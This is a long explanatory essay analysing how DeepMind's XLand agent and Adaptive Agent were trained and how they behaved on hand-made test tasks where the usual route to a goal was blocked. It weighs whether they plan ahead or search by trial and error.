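This mattered a great deal for the third generation, because its teacher had trained with self reward-play and had learned to leave rewarding states as well as reach them. A student that copied everything would have picked up both habits. With the modified loss, the student copied the teacher only while the goal was unsatisfied, and learned from ordinary reward what to do after succeeding.

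The best agent of the third generation then taught the fourth, and the best of the fourth taught the fifth. A style of searching that began under self reward-play could therefore have reached the final agent, which never trained with that rule. But it would also have had to last through a great deal of ordinary training, because copying stopped after the first 4 billion steps of a generation, while DeepMind's 13 saved versions of the fifth-generation agent were 10 billion steps apart. If the habit had reduced the agent's reward, training had plenty of time to remove it. Self reward-play may explain how the habit started, but it could have lasted only if it remained useful or at least harmless.

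### Hidden rules and dead ends in XLand 2.0

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes training the Adaptive Agent without self reward-play or any similar added reward. The agent's persistence must therefore have other causes, and its tasks are an obvious candidate.

The goals in XLand 2.0 are simpler than those in the original XLand. Each is a single relation or its negation, with no list of alternatives, and floors no longer appear in them. The difficulty comes from the production rules, each of which pairs a condition with a possibly empty list of objects to create.

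To build a single-player task, the generator picks a goal and adds between one and four rules that the player must trigger in sequence to get the objects it needs. The world starts with the ingredients for the first rule and up to ten distractors, which are objects that play no part in the solution. For example, the goal might be to hold a black cube when there isn't one in the room. Bringing a yellow sphere near a purple pyramid creates a purple cube, and picking up the purple cube turns it black.

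The generator then adds dead ends, which are rules that are triggered by distractors or objects the solution requires, but that create only distractors. In the imagined task, the purple pyramid might turn into a useless black pyramid if it came near a black sphere, which would put the goal out of reach until the world reset. Bauer and colleagues included dead ends to discourage the agent from triggering every rule it could.

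Finally, the generator hides some information from the player. It can hide a whole rule, so that the player knows only that the rule exists. It can replace one object with a numbered placeholder wherever it occurs in the rules. It can also hide the relation in a condition, so that the player knows which objects matter but not what to do with them.

In these tasks, the Adaptive Agent often cannot simply walk to the right object and pick it up, because the object does not exist yet. It therefore trained repeatedly on something like a blocked route, whereas the XLand agent could reliably walk to its target in training. The Adaptive Agent's success on new tasks of this kind is impressive learning, but it goes less far beyond its training than the XLand agent's ramp-building did.

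### Several attempts with one memory

The Adaptive Agent trained on episodes of one to six trials. Each trial in an episode starts from the same state, except for the direction the agent faces, so what it has learned about the rules still holds.

A simple calculation shows how much it helps to remember earlier trials. Suppose the rules are hidden and the agent brings objects together in pairs, in random order. One pair creates the object it needs, three pairs are dead ends that ruin the trial, and the rest do nothing. If the agent has enough time to try every pair, it has a 1 in 4 chance of finding the useful one before a dead end. An agent that forgets everything at each reset needs 4 trials on average to succeed. An agent that remembers the dead ends and avoids them needs 2.5 on average and never more than 4.

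Training can reinforce this use of memory because reward from later trials counts towards earlier actions. Discounting continues across the resets between trials, so an action that reveals a rule in the first trial can get credit for reward in the second. To see what repeated trials contributed, Bauer and colleagues trained a comparison agent in the same way but with only one trial per episode, so it had no later trial in which to use its discoveries. The two agents scored about equally well when given a single attempt at a task.

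The Adaptive Agent does not seem to take more risks when it has more trials left, although its inputs include the number remaining. Its scores in the first of eight trials were almost identical to its scores when it had only one trial. An agent that planned its exploration might give up some early reward to learn more about the rules. According to Bauer and colleagues, this may not help on these tasks, or training may have discouraged it, because reward in every trial counted and later reward counted for less. Alternatively, the agent may have only one way of searching, which it uses however many trials are left.

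The XLand agent's recurrent network has to compress everything it has seen into a running internal state. The Adaptive Agent instead uses a Transformer-XL, which stores a record of its recent activity and can draw on particular moments in it. In the main experiments this memory effectively covered about 1,800 steps, or six 300-step trials, so even in the longest training episodes, information from the first trial could still influence the agent's choices in the sixth.

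### Selecting tasks by regret

Bauer and colleagues selected training tasks by estimating the agent's regret, the difference between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. Nobody knows the best possible score for millions of generated tasks, so they used the size of the errors in the agent's value predictions as a substitute. At each step the error is

δₜ = |rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − vₜ|,

where vₜ is the value that the agent predicts at step t. If it never earns reward on a task and has learned to expect none, the error is |0 + 0 − 0| = 0. If it always succeeds and predicts its reward accurately, the error is also close to 0. The error is large when the agent's prospects change unexpectedly. For example, if it predicts a value of 5 and then stumbles on a solution that raises its prediction to 9, the error is about 4 when γ is close to 1.

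The program averages these errors over the last trial only, because the agent is still exploring in earlier trials and surprises there don't mean that it is playing badly. By the last trial it has had time to learn the rules, so a surprise is better evidence that it has not mastered the task. The program keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the largest errors and trains the agent only on those. It keeps testing new tasks, and any that produce larger errors than the lowest-ranked tasks in the archive replace them.

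Like the XLand filters, this method tends to drop tasks on which the agent always fails. The agent spends most of its time on tasks where even its last attempt might succeed or fail. The measure is imperfect, though, because these errors also tend to grow as the agent earns more reward.

In some other experiments, Bauer and colleagues used a filter that compares the agent with a policy that does nothing. A task can meet the comparison requirement if the agent does worse than this policy in at least three of ten episodes. The accepted tasks could therefore include some where the goal was already satisfied and the agent ruined it by interfering. An agent trained this way has some reason to learn to hold back as well as to persist.

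### A model that looks half a second ahead

The Adaptive Agent learned with an algorithm called Muesli, which trains the network to make short-range predictions alongside its policy. A small recurrent network takes the output of the memory and predicts the rewards, values and action probabilities for the current step and the next four. Training then compares the predictions with what happened. For reward, the loss is

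L = (r̂₀ − rₜ)² + (r̂₁ − rₜ₊₁)² + … + (r̂₄ − rₜ₊₄)²,

where r̂ᵢ is the reward predicted for i steps ahead. The losses for value and action probabilities work similarly. None of them requires the model to predict images or the positions of objects.

The agent makes 7.5 observations per second, so four steps cover just over half a second. This is long enough to predict that reward will start when the agent picks up a cube, but far too short to follow the cube across the room. The value predictions cover a longer period because they summarise all the reward expected from then on. The model could therefore capture that combining two objects had raised the agent's expected reward without representing the steps that would lead to that reward.

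The algorithm in *Muesli* (2021) uses the predictions during training to look one step ahead and estimate which actions are better than the agent's usual choice. It then makes those actions more likely. When the agent acts, its policy network produces the action probabilities directly, without searching through possible futures.

Bauer and colleagues call their method model-based, a term that also covers agents like PlaNet, which compares many imagined sequences of actions before choosing one. The Adaptive Agent has no such procedure. If it plans at all, the planning must happen within its memory and policy networks. Training does not rule this out, and learning to predict reward favors keeping track of what its actions bring about.

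The XLand agent had even less direct training in prediction. It learned with a different algorithm, V-MPO, and its additional training targets were the value of its options and whether the relations in its goal currently held. None of these targets trained it to predict how an action would change the world. It may have learned to do so anyway, because foresight would help it earn reward faster.

### Only one agent sees its reward

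The XLand agent's policy never receives its reward as an input. During training, a separate part of the network that predicts value received the previous reward, which sped up learning, but that part does not choose actions. The agent therefore has to judge success from what it sees, and because the goal changes from task to task, no single familiar scene can indicate success in all of them.

The Adaptive Agent does receive its previous reward, so it could in principle ignore the goal and combine objects until it gets a reward, then do the same thing in the next trial. This would be slow in a room with many objects, and knowing the goal would help the agent choose where to begin. But the routine could still look like determined pursuit of a goal to someone watching.

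The same behaviour can therefore mean different things in the two agents. If the XLand agent stops moving objects as soon as the scene satisfies an unfamiliar goal, it has probably compared the scene with the goal in some way, whereas the Adaptive Agent may only be responding to the reward. But the reward signal makes it much easier for the Adaptive Agent to learn from failure, because it shows which combinations earned nothing.

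### What training leads us to expect on a new task

If we put the trained XLand agent in a room without a ramp, we should expect it to keep moving around and handling objects until the scene appears to satisfy its goal, and then to stop. Waiting rarely led to reward in training, and the tasks it practised on almost always had a solution within its abilities. We should expect little caution, since it never trained in a world where it could get trapped.

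The Adaptive Agent should also keep trying, but repeat fewer mistakes and succeed faster in later trials. Its training punished careless combinations of objects, so it should be more selective about what it combines. If the first trial ends in a dead end, the agent should try something else after the reset.

Neither set of expectations requires an agent to work out in advance which action will succeed. But training rewards foresight wherever the network can acquire it, because wasted attempts reduce the reward an agent earns. Most likely, an agent chooses well in situations that were common in its training and uses trial and error elsewhere. Stooke and colleagues similarly describe the XLand agent's experimenting as a possible "fallback" for when it cannot generalise through understanding.

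It would be more surprising if the XLand agent consistently chose a suitable object on its first try in rooms that its training generator could never have produced, or if it avoided a trap without having encountered one before.

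## What did the XLand agent do when the usual route was missing?

DeepMind's main test for the XLand agent contained 11,746 tasks. Stooke and colleagues paired worlds with games in 1,678 ways and ran each pairing with seven different co-players, from one that never moves to agents trained earlier in the project. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of these tasks. Stooke and colleagues judged the rest impossible even for a human, and none of DeepMind's agents ever scored in them. Nearly all of these required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics bug had put the target out of reach.

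This is a strong result about breadth, but it provides little evidence about how the agent handles blocked routes. The agent counts as taking part if it earns reward on a single step out of 900, and the test worlds came from much the same generator as the training worlds, so the usual methods generally worked. The 42 tasks that DeepMind's researchers wrote by hand provide better evidence. The agent earned reward at least once in 36 of them and never in the other six.

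| Task with no reward | What the agent had to do | Closest task with some reward |
|---|---|---|
| Find Cube With Teaser | Reach a cube that it can see but can't walk straight to | The same problem with a floor as the target |
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a target on a higher floor | None on the list |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Reach an object on the other side of a wide gap | The same problem with a narrower gap |
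| Make Follow Easy | Lead a player that follows it onto a coloured floor | None on the list |
| Make Follow Hard | The same, with a higher and smaller floor | None on the list |
| Sheep Herder | Make another player stand near certain objects | None on the list |

Some of the 36 successes mean little. In Stay Where You Spawn, the agent earns reward for remaining where it starts, so it scores on the first step even if it wanders off afterward. In the two Object Permanence tasks, it sees a yellow cube on one side and a black cube on the other, then has to take the correct path after losing sight of both. An agent that picked a path at random would still get some reward eventually.

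The agent failed Find Cube With Teaser, where it could see the cube but apparently had to take a detour to reach it. The task needs no tools, and the agent did find a cube in another complex world where the target wasn't shown as a lure. In the teaser task, it may have kept heading for what it could see, a mistake that Portia spiders avoid with a simple rule. But Stooke and colleagues don't describe how it failed, and the layout may just have been difficult.

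### A ledge without a ramp

In the best-known episode, the agent has to reach the purple pyramid on a raised floor without a ramp, which it never had to do in training.

The agent first moves around a red block, as if looking for a ramp. Then it starts throwing objects around. About five seconds into the episode, a slab lands partly on the upper floor, and the agent freezes it there with its gadget. A moment later, the pyramid is in view with the frozen slab leading up to it, and the agent's value estimate rises steeply. The agent walks up the slab and reaches the pyramid.

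Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have thrown the objects to look for a ramp hidden underneath, or that the throwing may be "simply an emergent heuristic behaviour" of stirring up its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do. Neither reading requires the agent to know, when it throws the slab, that a slab can serve as a ramp.

The timing of the value estimate also counts against a plan. The agent takes 7.5 steps a second and its discount factor is 0.99, so if it were certain of reaching the pyramid in five seconds, it should already predict about 0.99³⁷, or 69%, of the value it will predict on arrival. An agent carrying out a plan it could rely on would therefore show a fairly gentle rise. A steep jump once the slab is in place suggests that the network had not been predicting success until then. (This assumes that the value estimate is reasonably accurate in a world unlike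 any in training, which it may not be.)

The freezing is harder to attribute to luck, because it came before the jump. The agent used its gadget to freeze the slab while it was in a useful position. It might have recognised a possible ramp before its value estimate reflected this. It might also have had a habit of freezing moving objects, which would often have helped in training. Stooke and colleagues give the example of a player that needs to be near a rolling sphere and freezes it to stop it getting away.

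From that point on, the agent could rely on familiar skills, because its training worlds were full of ramps and it had often climbed a slope to reach a target. The simplest account is that a fairly undirected search produced something that looked like a ramp, and the agent then did what it normally does with ramps. Even so, the agent did more than check whether the goal was satisfied. That check alone would have given it no reason to stop throwing things when the slab landed, since the pyramid was no closer than before. To use the half-finished solution, the agent had to recognise that reward was now within reach.

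We don't know how reliably the agent does this. Stooke and colleagues chose the episode as a case study of interesting behaviour, and they don't report how often the agent got up the ledge or which objects it tried first. DeepMind also published clips of the same agents reaching the pyramid in several different ways, so it wasn't a unique accident. The announcement includes a chart of scores on a "Tool use" level at three points in training, but the scores mix how often an agent succeeds with how quickly. Without a count of first choices over many rooms, we can't tell whether the agent picks suitable objects more often than chance.

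### Three cubes in an open room

Another episode lasts longer and shows more of the search. The agent is in a large open room with only three cubes within reach. The black and yellow cubes must both be near the purple cube but not near each other.

The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle and some space on either side. If the purple cube is half a metre wide and the agent leaves 40 centimetres on each side, both outer cubes are within the one-metre limit for being near the purple cube, but they are 1.3 metres from each other. Pushing all three cubes together or leaving them scattered will usually fail. One of the eight true-false combinations of the three statements earns reward, but far fewer than one in eight of the possible arrangements in the room do.

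The agent begins by bringing the cubes together. At around ten seconds, the yellow and black cubes are too close, and the agent looks over the scene and then moves them again. It keeps checking and moving the cubes for the next few dozen seconds. At around 50 seconds, it stumbles on an arrangement that works, looks it over and stops moving the cubes.

An agent that understood the problem at ten seconds could have solved it with one move, by carrying the black cube to the far side of the purple one. Solving it at 50 seconds left time for at most about 525 steps of reward, compared with about 825 at ten seconds. Training rewarded faster solutions, so the agent probably couldn't work out the arrangement in advance. This episode led Stooke and colleagues to describe such experimenting as a possible fallback.

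The best evidence in this episode that the goal partly guided the agent's behaviour is that the agent stopped once the puzzle was solved. It had been moving cubes for most of a minute, and no reward signal indicated that the puzzle was solved. It also can't have memorised what a solved version looks like if the combination of statements was new to it.

But the value estimate doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it stayed low even after the agent had stopped. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent at that point as "clearly not content". The part of the network that chooses actions may have registered the success before the value prediction did, or the agent might have paused without registering it. A researcher could find out by letting the agent reach many nearly correct arrangements and counting how often it stops at those, but the published case is a single run.

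### A sphere that the agent may not hold

In Stop Rolling, a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope. The agent earns reward whenever the sphere is not touching the red floor at the bottom and the agent is not holding it, so the obvious method of holding the sphere earns no reward.

Stooke and colleagues compared the final agents of the fourth and fifth generations. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifts the sphere and lets it drop. Each drop earns a little reward because a sphere in mid-air is neither held nor on the floor. Under ordinary gravity, a one-metre fall would take just under half a second, or about three steps. The fifth-generation agent throws the sphere up the slope and tries to block it with its body. It often traps the sphere between itself and the wall, then stands still and collects reward for the rest of the episode.

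Both agents received the same goal and found a way around the ban on holding, but they used different methods. Someone who saw only the fourth-generation agent could easily mistake its lack of skill for a different goal, that of tossing the sphere, because its method looks so unlike the intended one.

It is less clear why the later agent does better. It might predict that a trapped sphere will stay where it is. But it also had much more training on reward that continues for as long as the goal is satisfied, which can teach an agent to prefer stable situations without predicting anything about spheres. Competitive games would have strengthened this preference, since an object pinned against a wall is harder for an opponent to take. The comparison shows that more training on other tasks improved the agent's method on this one, but not how the agent chose that method.

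### The chasm and the second ramp

The gap tasks resemble the ledge, except that a chasm separates the agent from the object it has to reach. The agent could build a ramp across, but it falls in and cannot get out, so it stays there until the episode ends. Stooke and colleagues discuss the gap tasks as failures in which the agent never scored, although their list of results shows some reward on the narrower of the two gaps.

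The agent probably had the goal here, since being near an object is among the simplest goals in XLand and the agent handles it well elsewhere. Avoiding the chasm also takes little skill, because the agent could just stand still. But it lacked a correct expectation of what would happen after the fall. In training, it could always walk back after stepping off an edge, losing only the time that took. Stooke and colleagues write that such agents "assume that they cannot get trapped".

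An agent that predicted consequences well in its training worlds could make the same mistake, because everything it had learned about pits would lead it to predict a way out. So the fall doesn't prove that the agent runs on habit. It does show the weakness of trial and error, which works only if the agent can recover from its errors. A bad arrangement in the three-cube room wasted only a few seconds, but the first bad move in the chasm ended the attempt, so the agent had no chance to use what it learned.

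The agent also fails at tasks that need several ramps, never reaching a target at the top of more than one inaccessible floor. It has the same kind of goal as in the ledge episode and at least some of the required skills, since it has climbed one improvised ramp. If luck plays a large part in building each ramp, we'd expect it to fail. For example, if it had a 30% chance of getting up any one ledge in the time available, its chance of getting up three in a row would be 0.3³, or less than 3%, even with the same amount of time for each.

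Even an agent that planned might fail at handling the objects, because it would have to carry suitable ones up to the first floor to build from there, and a frozen slab comes loose after five seconds. The failure is good evidence that the agent can't reliably repeat what it did at the ledge, but poor evidence about whether it lacks planning or dexterity. It would help to test the agent with the right slab already next to each ledge. If it still failed, clumsiness in carrying objects would be a less likely explanation.

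### When the obstacle is another player

Another player can also block a route. In one hand-written game, modelled on rock-paper-scissors, the agent can score by holding a yellow, purple or black sphere, but each colour loses to one of the others. The opponent always goes for the yellow sphere, so the agent can earn reward with the purple sphere but not with the black one.

The fourth-generation agent tends to pick up a sphere at random, and gets nothing when it picks black. The fifth-generation agent does better by stealing the yellow sphere and holding on to it while the opponent tries to get it back. Neither agent deliberately goes for the purple sphere, which would be easier to keep because the opponent wouldn't try to take it. Stealing the yellow sphere instead would be an odd choice for an agent that compared the outcomes of all its options, and makes more sense as a general habit.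 Stooke and colleagues noticed a related habit, in which the agent uses its tagging gadget on players who hold an object connected with its goal, whatever those players intend to do with it.

In another experiment, the agent had to put either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while its opponent wanted the yellow one on a grey floor. Stooke and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for each pairing of 13 saved versions of the fifth-generation agent. Later versions more often chose the purple sphere, which the opponent didn't want, although this didn't necessarily raise their scores. Stooke and colleagues call this conflict avoidance, which would suggest more foresight. However, they describe only one world and one colouring of the game, so an agent that had simply come to prefer purple spheres would have produced the same pattern. Swapping the colours would be an easy way to test for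 such a preference.

The agent's clearest failure with other players is in a task called Make Follow. The agent earns reward when the other player touches a particular floor, and that player is programmed to follow the agent. The agent only has to walk to the floor and wait, but it never does this successfully without further training. Stooke and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of theory of mind, meaning an understanding of what others are trying to do. The agent can't see the other player's goal, so it would have to experiment with that player's behaviour to discover that the player follows it, but it doesn't experiment.

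This limits how general we can call the agent's experimentation. The agent moves cubes, looks at the result and moves them again, but it doesn't seem to walk about, watch how another player responds and use what it finds. It can affect other players in cruder ways, though. In several hand-written tasks, it earned reward for keeping another player off a floor, which it could do with its tagging gadget.

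Make Follow is the only failure where a missing goal is a serious possibility. Most tasks that require another player to be on a certain floor are hopeless if that player won't cooperate, and DeepMind's filter against hard tasks tended to remove them from training. The agent therefore probably had little practice at getting another player onto a particular floor. It may have processed the goal description correctly but not known how to influence the other player. Or the description may never have affected its movements the way "be near the purple pyramid" does. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could check whether the agent behaves differently when the named floor changes from red to blue. If it doesn't, the goal was probably not guiding it.

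### Another half-hour of training

Stooke and colleagues also finetuned the agent on some of the hand-written tasks, training it for another 100 million steps on each one. This took about 30 minutes of real time and used none of the changing task filters or competing populations from the earlier training. They compared the result with the unmodified agent and with a new network given the same amount of training from scratch.

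No agent can score more than 900 on a task, so 900 served as an upper bound. The bound is loose because even a perfect player needs time to reach its target.

| Agent | Average score as a share of 900 |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | at least 9% |
| XLand agent without further training | 39% |
| XLand agent after 100 million more steps | 77% |

Finetuning improved the score on every task Stooke and colleagues tried, and the new network earned nothing on most of them. They also report an average improvement of 340%, much larger than the step from 39% to 77% would suggest. Tasks where the agent started close to zero can dominate an average of percentage gains. The chosen tasks also seem harder than most, since the agent averaged 585 out of 900, or 65%, on the whole hand-written set without finetuning.

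After finetuning on Make Follow Easy, the agent consistently led the other player to the red floor. So its network could represent a successful policy for this task, and its existing abilities probably made that policy easier to find. But the reward was adjusting the agent's weights throughout the hundred million steps of finetuning, so the agent was not working its way around an obstacle by itself. That many steps is about 111,000 full episodes, or five months of continuous play at normal speed. Finetuning could have taught the agent to understand followers, or just to stand on the red floor when this goal appears. Either would produce the same improved score.

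### What readers made of it in 2021

The paper drew a good deal of attention from people worried about where AI was heading. In *DeepMind*, a post sharing the announcement on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo called the work a proof of concept for goal-directed AI. The DeepMind researcher who edited the Alignment Newsletter's *AN #159* made the paper its highlight, under a title about agents that "know how to experiment".

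One commenter in the forum discussion was less impressed, and thought the agent often tried vaguely relevant things until something worked, which made it good at recognising success but less good at finding efficient plans. Another replied, in effect, that this underrated the strategy, because the agent has to apply it to the right objects, save it for situations where it has no better idea and stop as soon as it works, a combination that deep reinforcement learning does not easily produce. Both commenters described an agent that knows when it has succeeded and searches without much foresight, and they disagreed mainly about how impressive that is.

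The most detailed response came from the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2021). In *How DeepMind's generally capable agents were trained*, 1a3orn argued that an agent can appear to anticipate events even if its learning algorithm never explicitly predicts them, because it has met many similar situations before. 1a3orn also credited the XLand agent with judging its own success without seeing its reward, and concluded that it was probably much stupider than a mouse, but among the first artificial agents worth comparing to one.

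1a3orn was more optimistic about the failures than the results alone would justify. Tool Use Climb 1 apparently required several ramps. 1a3orn strongly suspected that a slightly wider range of training worlds, including some where the agent had to build a ramp, would have made such tasks easy. That may be right, but such training would also have made the tasks useless for testing what the agent does when it hasn't been trained on how to reach the goal.

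## What did the Adaptive Agent do when the obvious method failed?

The XLand agent had only one attempt, which it used up when it fell into the chasm. The Adaptive Agent usually gets several attempts and keeps its memory between them, so researchers can measure how much it learns from a failure. Knowing how well an ideal agent could do helps in judging the results.

### Three spheres and ten seconds

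One of DeepMind's probe tasks, 3 Spheres Jumbled, is simple enough to solve on paper. The world contains three spheres, and only one of them creates the object the agent needs when held. Each trial lasts ten seconds, enough time to reach only one sphere. The agent starts with no information about which sphere is right, so on the first trial it can do no better than a 1 in 3 chance of success.

On the second trial, an agent that succeeded goes back to the same sphere, and one that failed picks one of the other two. The overall chance of success is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. By the third trial, the agent has either found the right sphere or ruled out the two wrong ones, so it always succeeds. An agent that forgets everything between trials stays at 1/3. An agent that remembers only the previous trial falls in between, because after two failures it may go back to the first sphere it tried.

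| Chance of success | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Remembers only the previous trial | 33% | 67% | 83% | 92% |
| Remembers every trial | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

On this task, the agent that remembers every trial is Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the correct probability for each possibility, updates those probabilities with everything it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. If sphere A fails, for example, the updated probability that sphere B is the right one is

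P(B | A fails) = P(A fails | B) × P(B) ÷ P(A fails) = (1 × 1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2.

But an agent doesn't have to calculate any of this, because the rule "try a new sphere until one works, then stick with it" leads to the same choices.

Training can produce this kind of behaviour without anyone programming the rule. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) studied networks with memory on prediction problems and bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. After meta-training, the networks behaved much like Bayes-optimal agents. Their computational structure was also similar, in that each system could approximately simulate the other. The networks' memory therefore seems to have held something comparable to the Bayes-optimal agent's probabilities.

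This blurs the contrast between goals and heuristics. On tasks like those in training, a perfectly trained routine and an explicit calculation of the best choice produce the same behaviour, so good adaptation alone can't show which one an agent uses. The result has two limits. In a bandit task the aim is always to get more payoff, so a network can do well without any internal state that specifies the current goal, whereas the Adaptive Agent's goal changes from task to task. A routine that is ideal for the training tasks may also do poorly on other tasks, so the Adaptive Agent's departures from ideal behaviour are better evidence of how it chooses than its successes are.

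Ideal behaviour in this sense does not include caution. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent is neutral to risk, so it would be indifferent between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. It is also neutral to ambiguity, so in a new situation it acts as if it knew the probabilities. People tend to be more careful when they realise they don't know what might happen. We should not expect the Adaptive Agent to slow down in an unfamiliar room unless slowing down earned reward in training.

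### A thousand new tasks

DeepMind tested the Adaptive Agent on 1,000 tasks from the same generator as its training tasks. The layouts were new, and a program rejected any test task whose combination of goal and production rules was in the training set. The agent played each task in separate episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials, although it had never trained on episodes of more than six. Bauer and colleagues scored the agent by dividing its reward in the last trial by the best result of a reference agent, a copy of the Adaptive Agent trained further on the test tasks. A score of 1 therefore means the agent did about as well as one that had trained on those tasks.

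With one trial, the agent earned some reward on 88% of the tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also reports two measures of how well it did with more experience.

| Measure | One trial | Last of thirteen trials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| 20th-percentile score | 0.04 | 0.61 |

Extra trials improved the agent's score on more than 80% of the tasks, and the second trial made the most difference. Since the world resets between trials and the weights stay fixed, the improvement must come from what the agent keeps in memory. The agent failed to adapt in this way when Bauer and colleagues replaced its Transformer-XL memory with a plain recurrent network of the same total size. Letting the recurrent network look back at stored moments recovered most of the difference.

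These figures don't show what the agent remembered. It may have learned which objects to combine, but it could also have learned where the objects were and reached them faster the next time. The agent earned some reward on 88% of tasks but scored above 0.8 on only 40%, which suggests that it often found a solution late in its first trial. Much of the later improvement could then come from reaching the solution faster.

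Four of the probe tasks, which DeepMind calls the Same Signature tasks, are a closer test of whether the agent learns rules. They have the same world, objects, goal and number of hidden rules, so they look identical to the agent at the start, but no fixed response to the opening scene can suit all four. In one, the agent only has to bring together two objects of matching colour. In another, it has to trigger all three rules, and in a third, two of the rules are dead ends. In the last, it has to destroy a black sphere before creating a yellow cube, because otherwise both vanish as soon as there is a clear line between them.

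In the colour-matching task, Bauer and colleagues saw the agent try different objects until it found the right rule. We'd expect this from an agent that learns the rules by experiment, but also from one that habitually combines whatever is nearby.

### Comparing the agent with people

To compare the agent with humans, Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 people to play the 30 single-player probe tasks. The players first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how the world works. Because people remember tasks they have already played, each player attempted each task in only one episode, of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. Technical problems prevented 3.4% of the 3,000 planned episodes. At least 17 people, and 19.3 on average, completed each combination of task and episode length. The agent played each combination 50 times because its results varied a good deal between runs.

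The players had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules before each trial, and they saw a sharper picture than the agent did (800 by 600 pixels rather than 96 by 72). But they played over a network, and some reported lag.

The median score rose with more trials for both people and the agent. To allow for lag and other differences, Bauer and colleagues rescaled each group's curve to its own range. The agent's curve then lay above the human one, so the agent improved at least as quickly as people did. By design, the rescaled curves don't show how well each group played in absolute terms. People and the agent may also have learned in different ways, even if they improved at a similar rate.

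The agent and the people also started with different experience. The agent had trained for 100 billion steps, which at 7.5 steps a second is about 420 years of play. The people had spent only a few practice sessions in XLand, but had handled real objects all their lives. The claim that the agent adapts on a human timescale applies to how it handles a new task after this training.

The agent and the human players both improved on most of the 30 tasks. One exception was Small Workstation, in which the player has to combine eight objects on a high plateau by triggering five rules, some more than once. A clumsy touch can knock an object over the edge. The agent could solve this task with all the rules visible, but the people couldn't. Bauer and colleagues attribute this difference to the fine control the task requires.

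This success is some of the better evidence that the agent uses information about consequences to choose its actions. Eight objects form 28 pairs, far too many to try in a trial of at most 40 seconds, and the agent needs several correct combinations before it earns anything. It probably used the visible rules to decide what to combine, although it may also have learned from earlier trials. Its training included many tasks with visible rules, so it had many chances to learn to follow them. Its success here doesn't show that it would work out the consequences of an action when no rule described them.

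### When the obvious action destroys the object

Five probe tasks directly block an obvious method. The agent has to discover the problem by encountering it, unless DeepMind made a version of the task with visible rules.

| Task | What goes wrong | What works |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong Pair Disappears | Two of the objects vanish if they meet | Combining a different pair, which creates the black cube named in the goal |
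| Irreversible Production | Several combinations can make the task unsolvable | Triggering only the useful rules |
| Push, Don't Lift | Lifting an object destroys it | Pushing the objects with the avatar's body |
| Spacer Tool | Lifting or touching either of two objects destroys it | Using a third object to push them together |
| Transform to Transport | Lifting or touching either of two objects destroys it | Turning one into something safe to carry, moving it and turning it back |

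*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes one run of Wrong Pair Disappears with three 20-second trials. In the first, the agent combines the wrong pair and scores 0. In the second, it finds the pair that makes the black cube and scores 13. In the third, it takes a better route and scores 16. With eight trials, its final score is close to the reference agent's.

Bauer and colleagues describe the early trials as hypothesis-driven exploration. The agent does change its method after a failure, which a forgetful agent would do only by luck. But the two rules share an object, so they involve only three kinds of object, which form three pairs. Once one pair has vanished, an agent that avoids repeating itself has two left to try, and it doesn't need a hypothesis about why the first pair failed. In the terms of the ledge example, the run rules out a forgetful agent fairly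 convincingly, but a remembering agent would look much the same as a predicting one.

Irreversible Production has more dead ends, so an agent has more to remember. It also comes in a version with every rule visible, which is a better test of foresight. In that version, an agent that can work out the consequences of the rules should avoid the dead ends from the first trial, while one that learns only from its own failures would have to trigger some of them first.

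Push, Don't Lift goes against the agent's training more directly, because almost all its training tasks required lifting and here lifting fails. But the agent can easily discover pushing by accident. An agent that walks into a cube pushes it, and if the cube moves towards its target without vanishing, the agent has seen that pushing is safe. Solving this task would therefore show that the agent can drop a well-practised method, but not that it had thought of pushing before it happened to push something. DeepMind also made a harder version with many distractors, in which a player who ignores the objects named in the goal has far more to try. A good result in that version would be stronger evidence that the goal guides the search.

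In the Spacer Tool task, the agent can't rely on a lucky accident, because bumping into one of the two objects destroys it and makes reward impossible in that trial. The agent has to pick up something else and use it to push that object in the right direction without touching the object itself. The agent can't solve this task, though people can. According to Bauer and colleagues, situations where one object must be used to move another are extremely rare in XLand.

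The XLand agent managed to use a slab as a ramp, but it could keep throwing objects until one landed in a useful place. In Spacer Tool, the tool is useful only while the agent controls it, and a mistake ruins the trial. Spacer Tool is therefore a much better test of whether an agent can choose a means for its effect, although an agent that chooses the right means could still fail because it is clumsy.

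The agent's failure at Transform to Transport is harder to blame on clumsiness, because once the agent has transformed the object, it only has to carry it, which it does all the time. But the first step makes the situation look worse by replacing an object the agent needs with one it doesn't. Reward arrives only after the agent has carried the substitute to the right place and changed it back. An agent that could predict this sequence would have a reason to start it, but one that repeats whatever has brought it closer to reward may never finish, because nothing along the way indicates progress.

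Even further training on the probe tasks did not teach the Adaptive Agent to solve either one, whereas finetuning had taught the XLand agent to solve Make Follow Easy. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a successful sequence of actions only after the agent has produced it, so more practice does not help an agent that never finds the solution by chance. The persistence that training rewarded helps only if the agent's usual ways of searching can find the solution.

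### Getting past a wall with a partner

DeepMind trained a separate version of the agent on a mix of single-player tasks and tasks for two players with the same goal. In Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, an opaque wall separates the players, so neither can reach everything they need. Two of the three initial objects are frozen in place, and the players have to pass three objects over the wall in a particular order.

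The agent played this task with a copy of itself, and the pair did better with more trials. With few trials, they explored various solutions, sometimes separately and sometimes together. With more, they divided the work and took more efficient paths. Extra trials improved performance on almost 90% of the tasks in the two-player test set.

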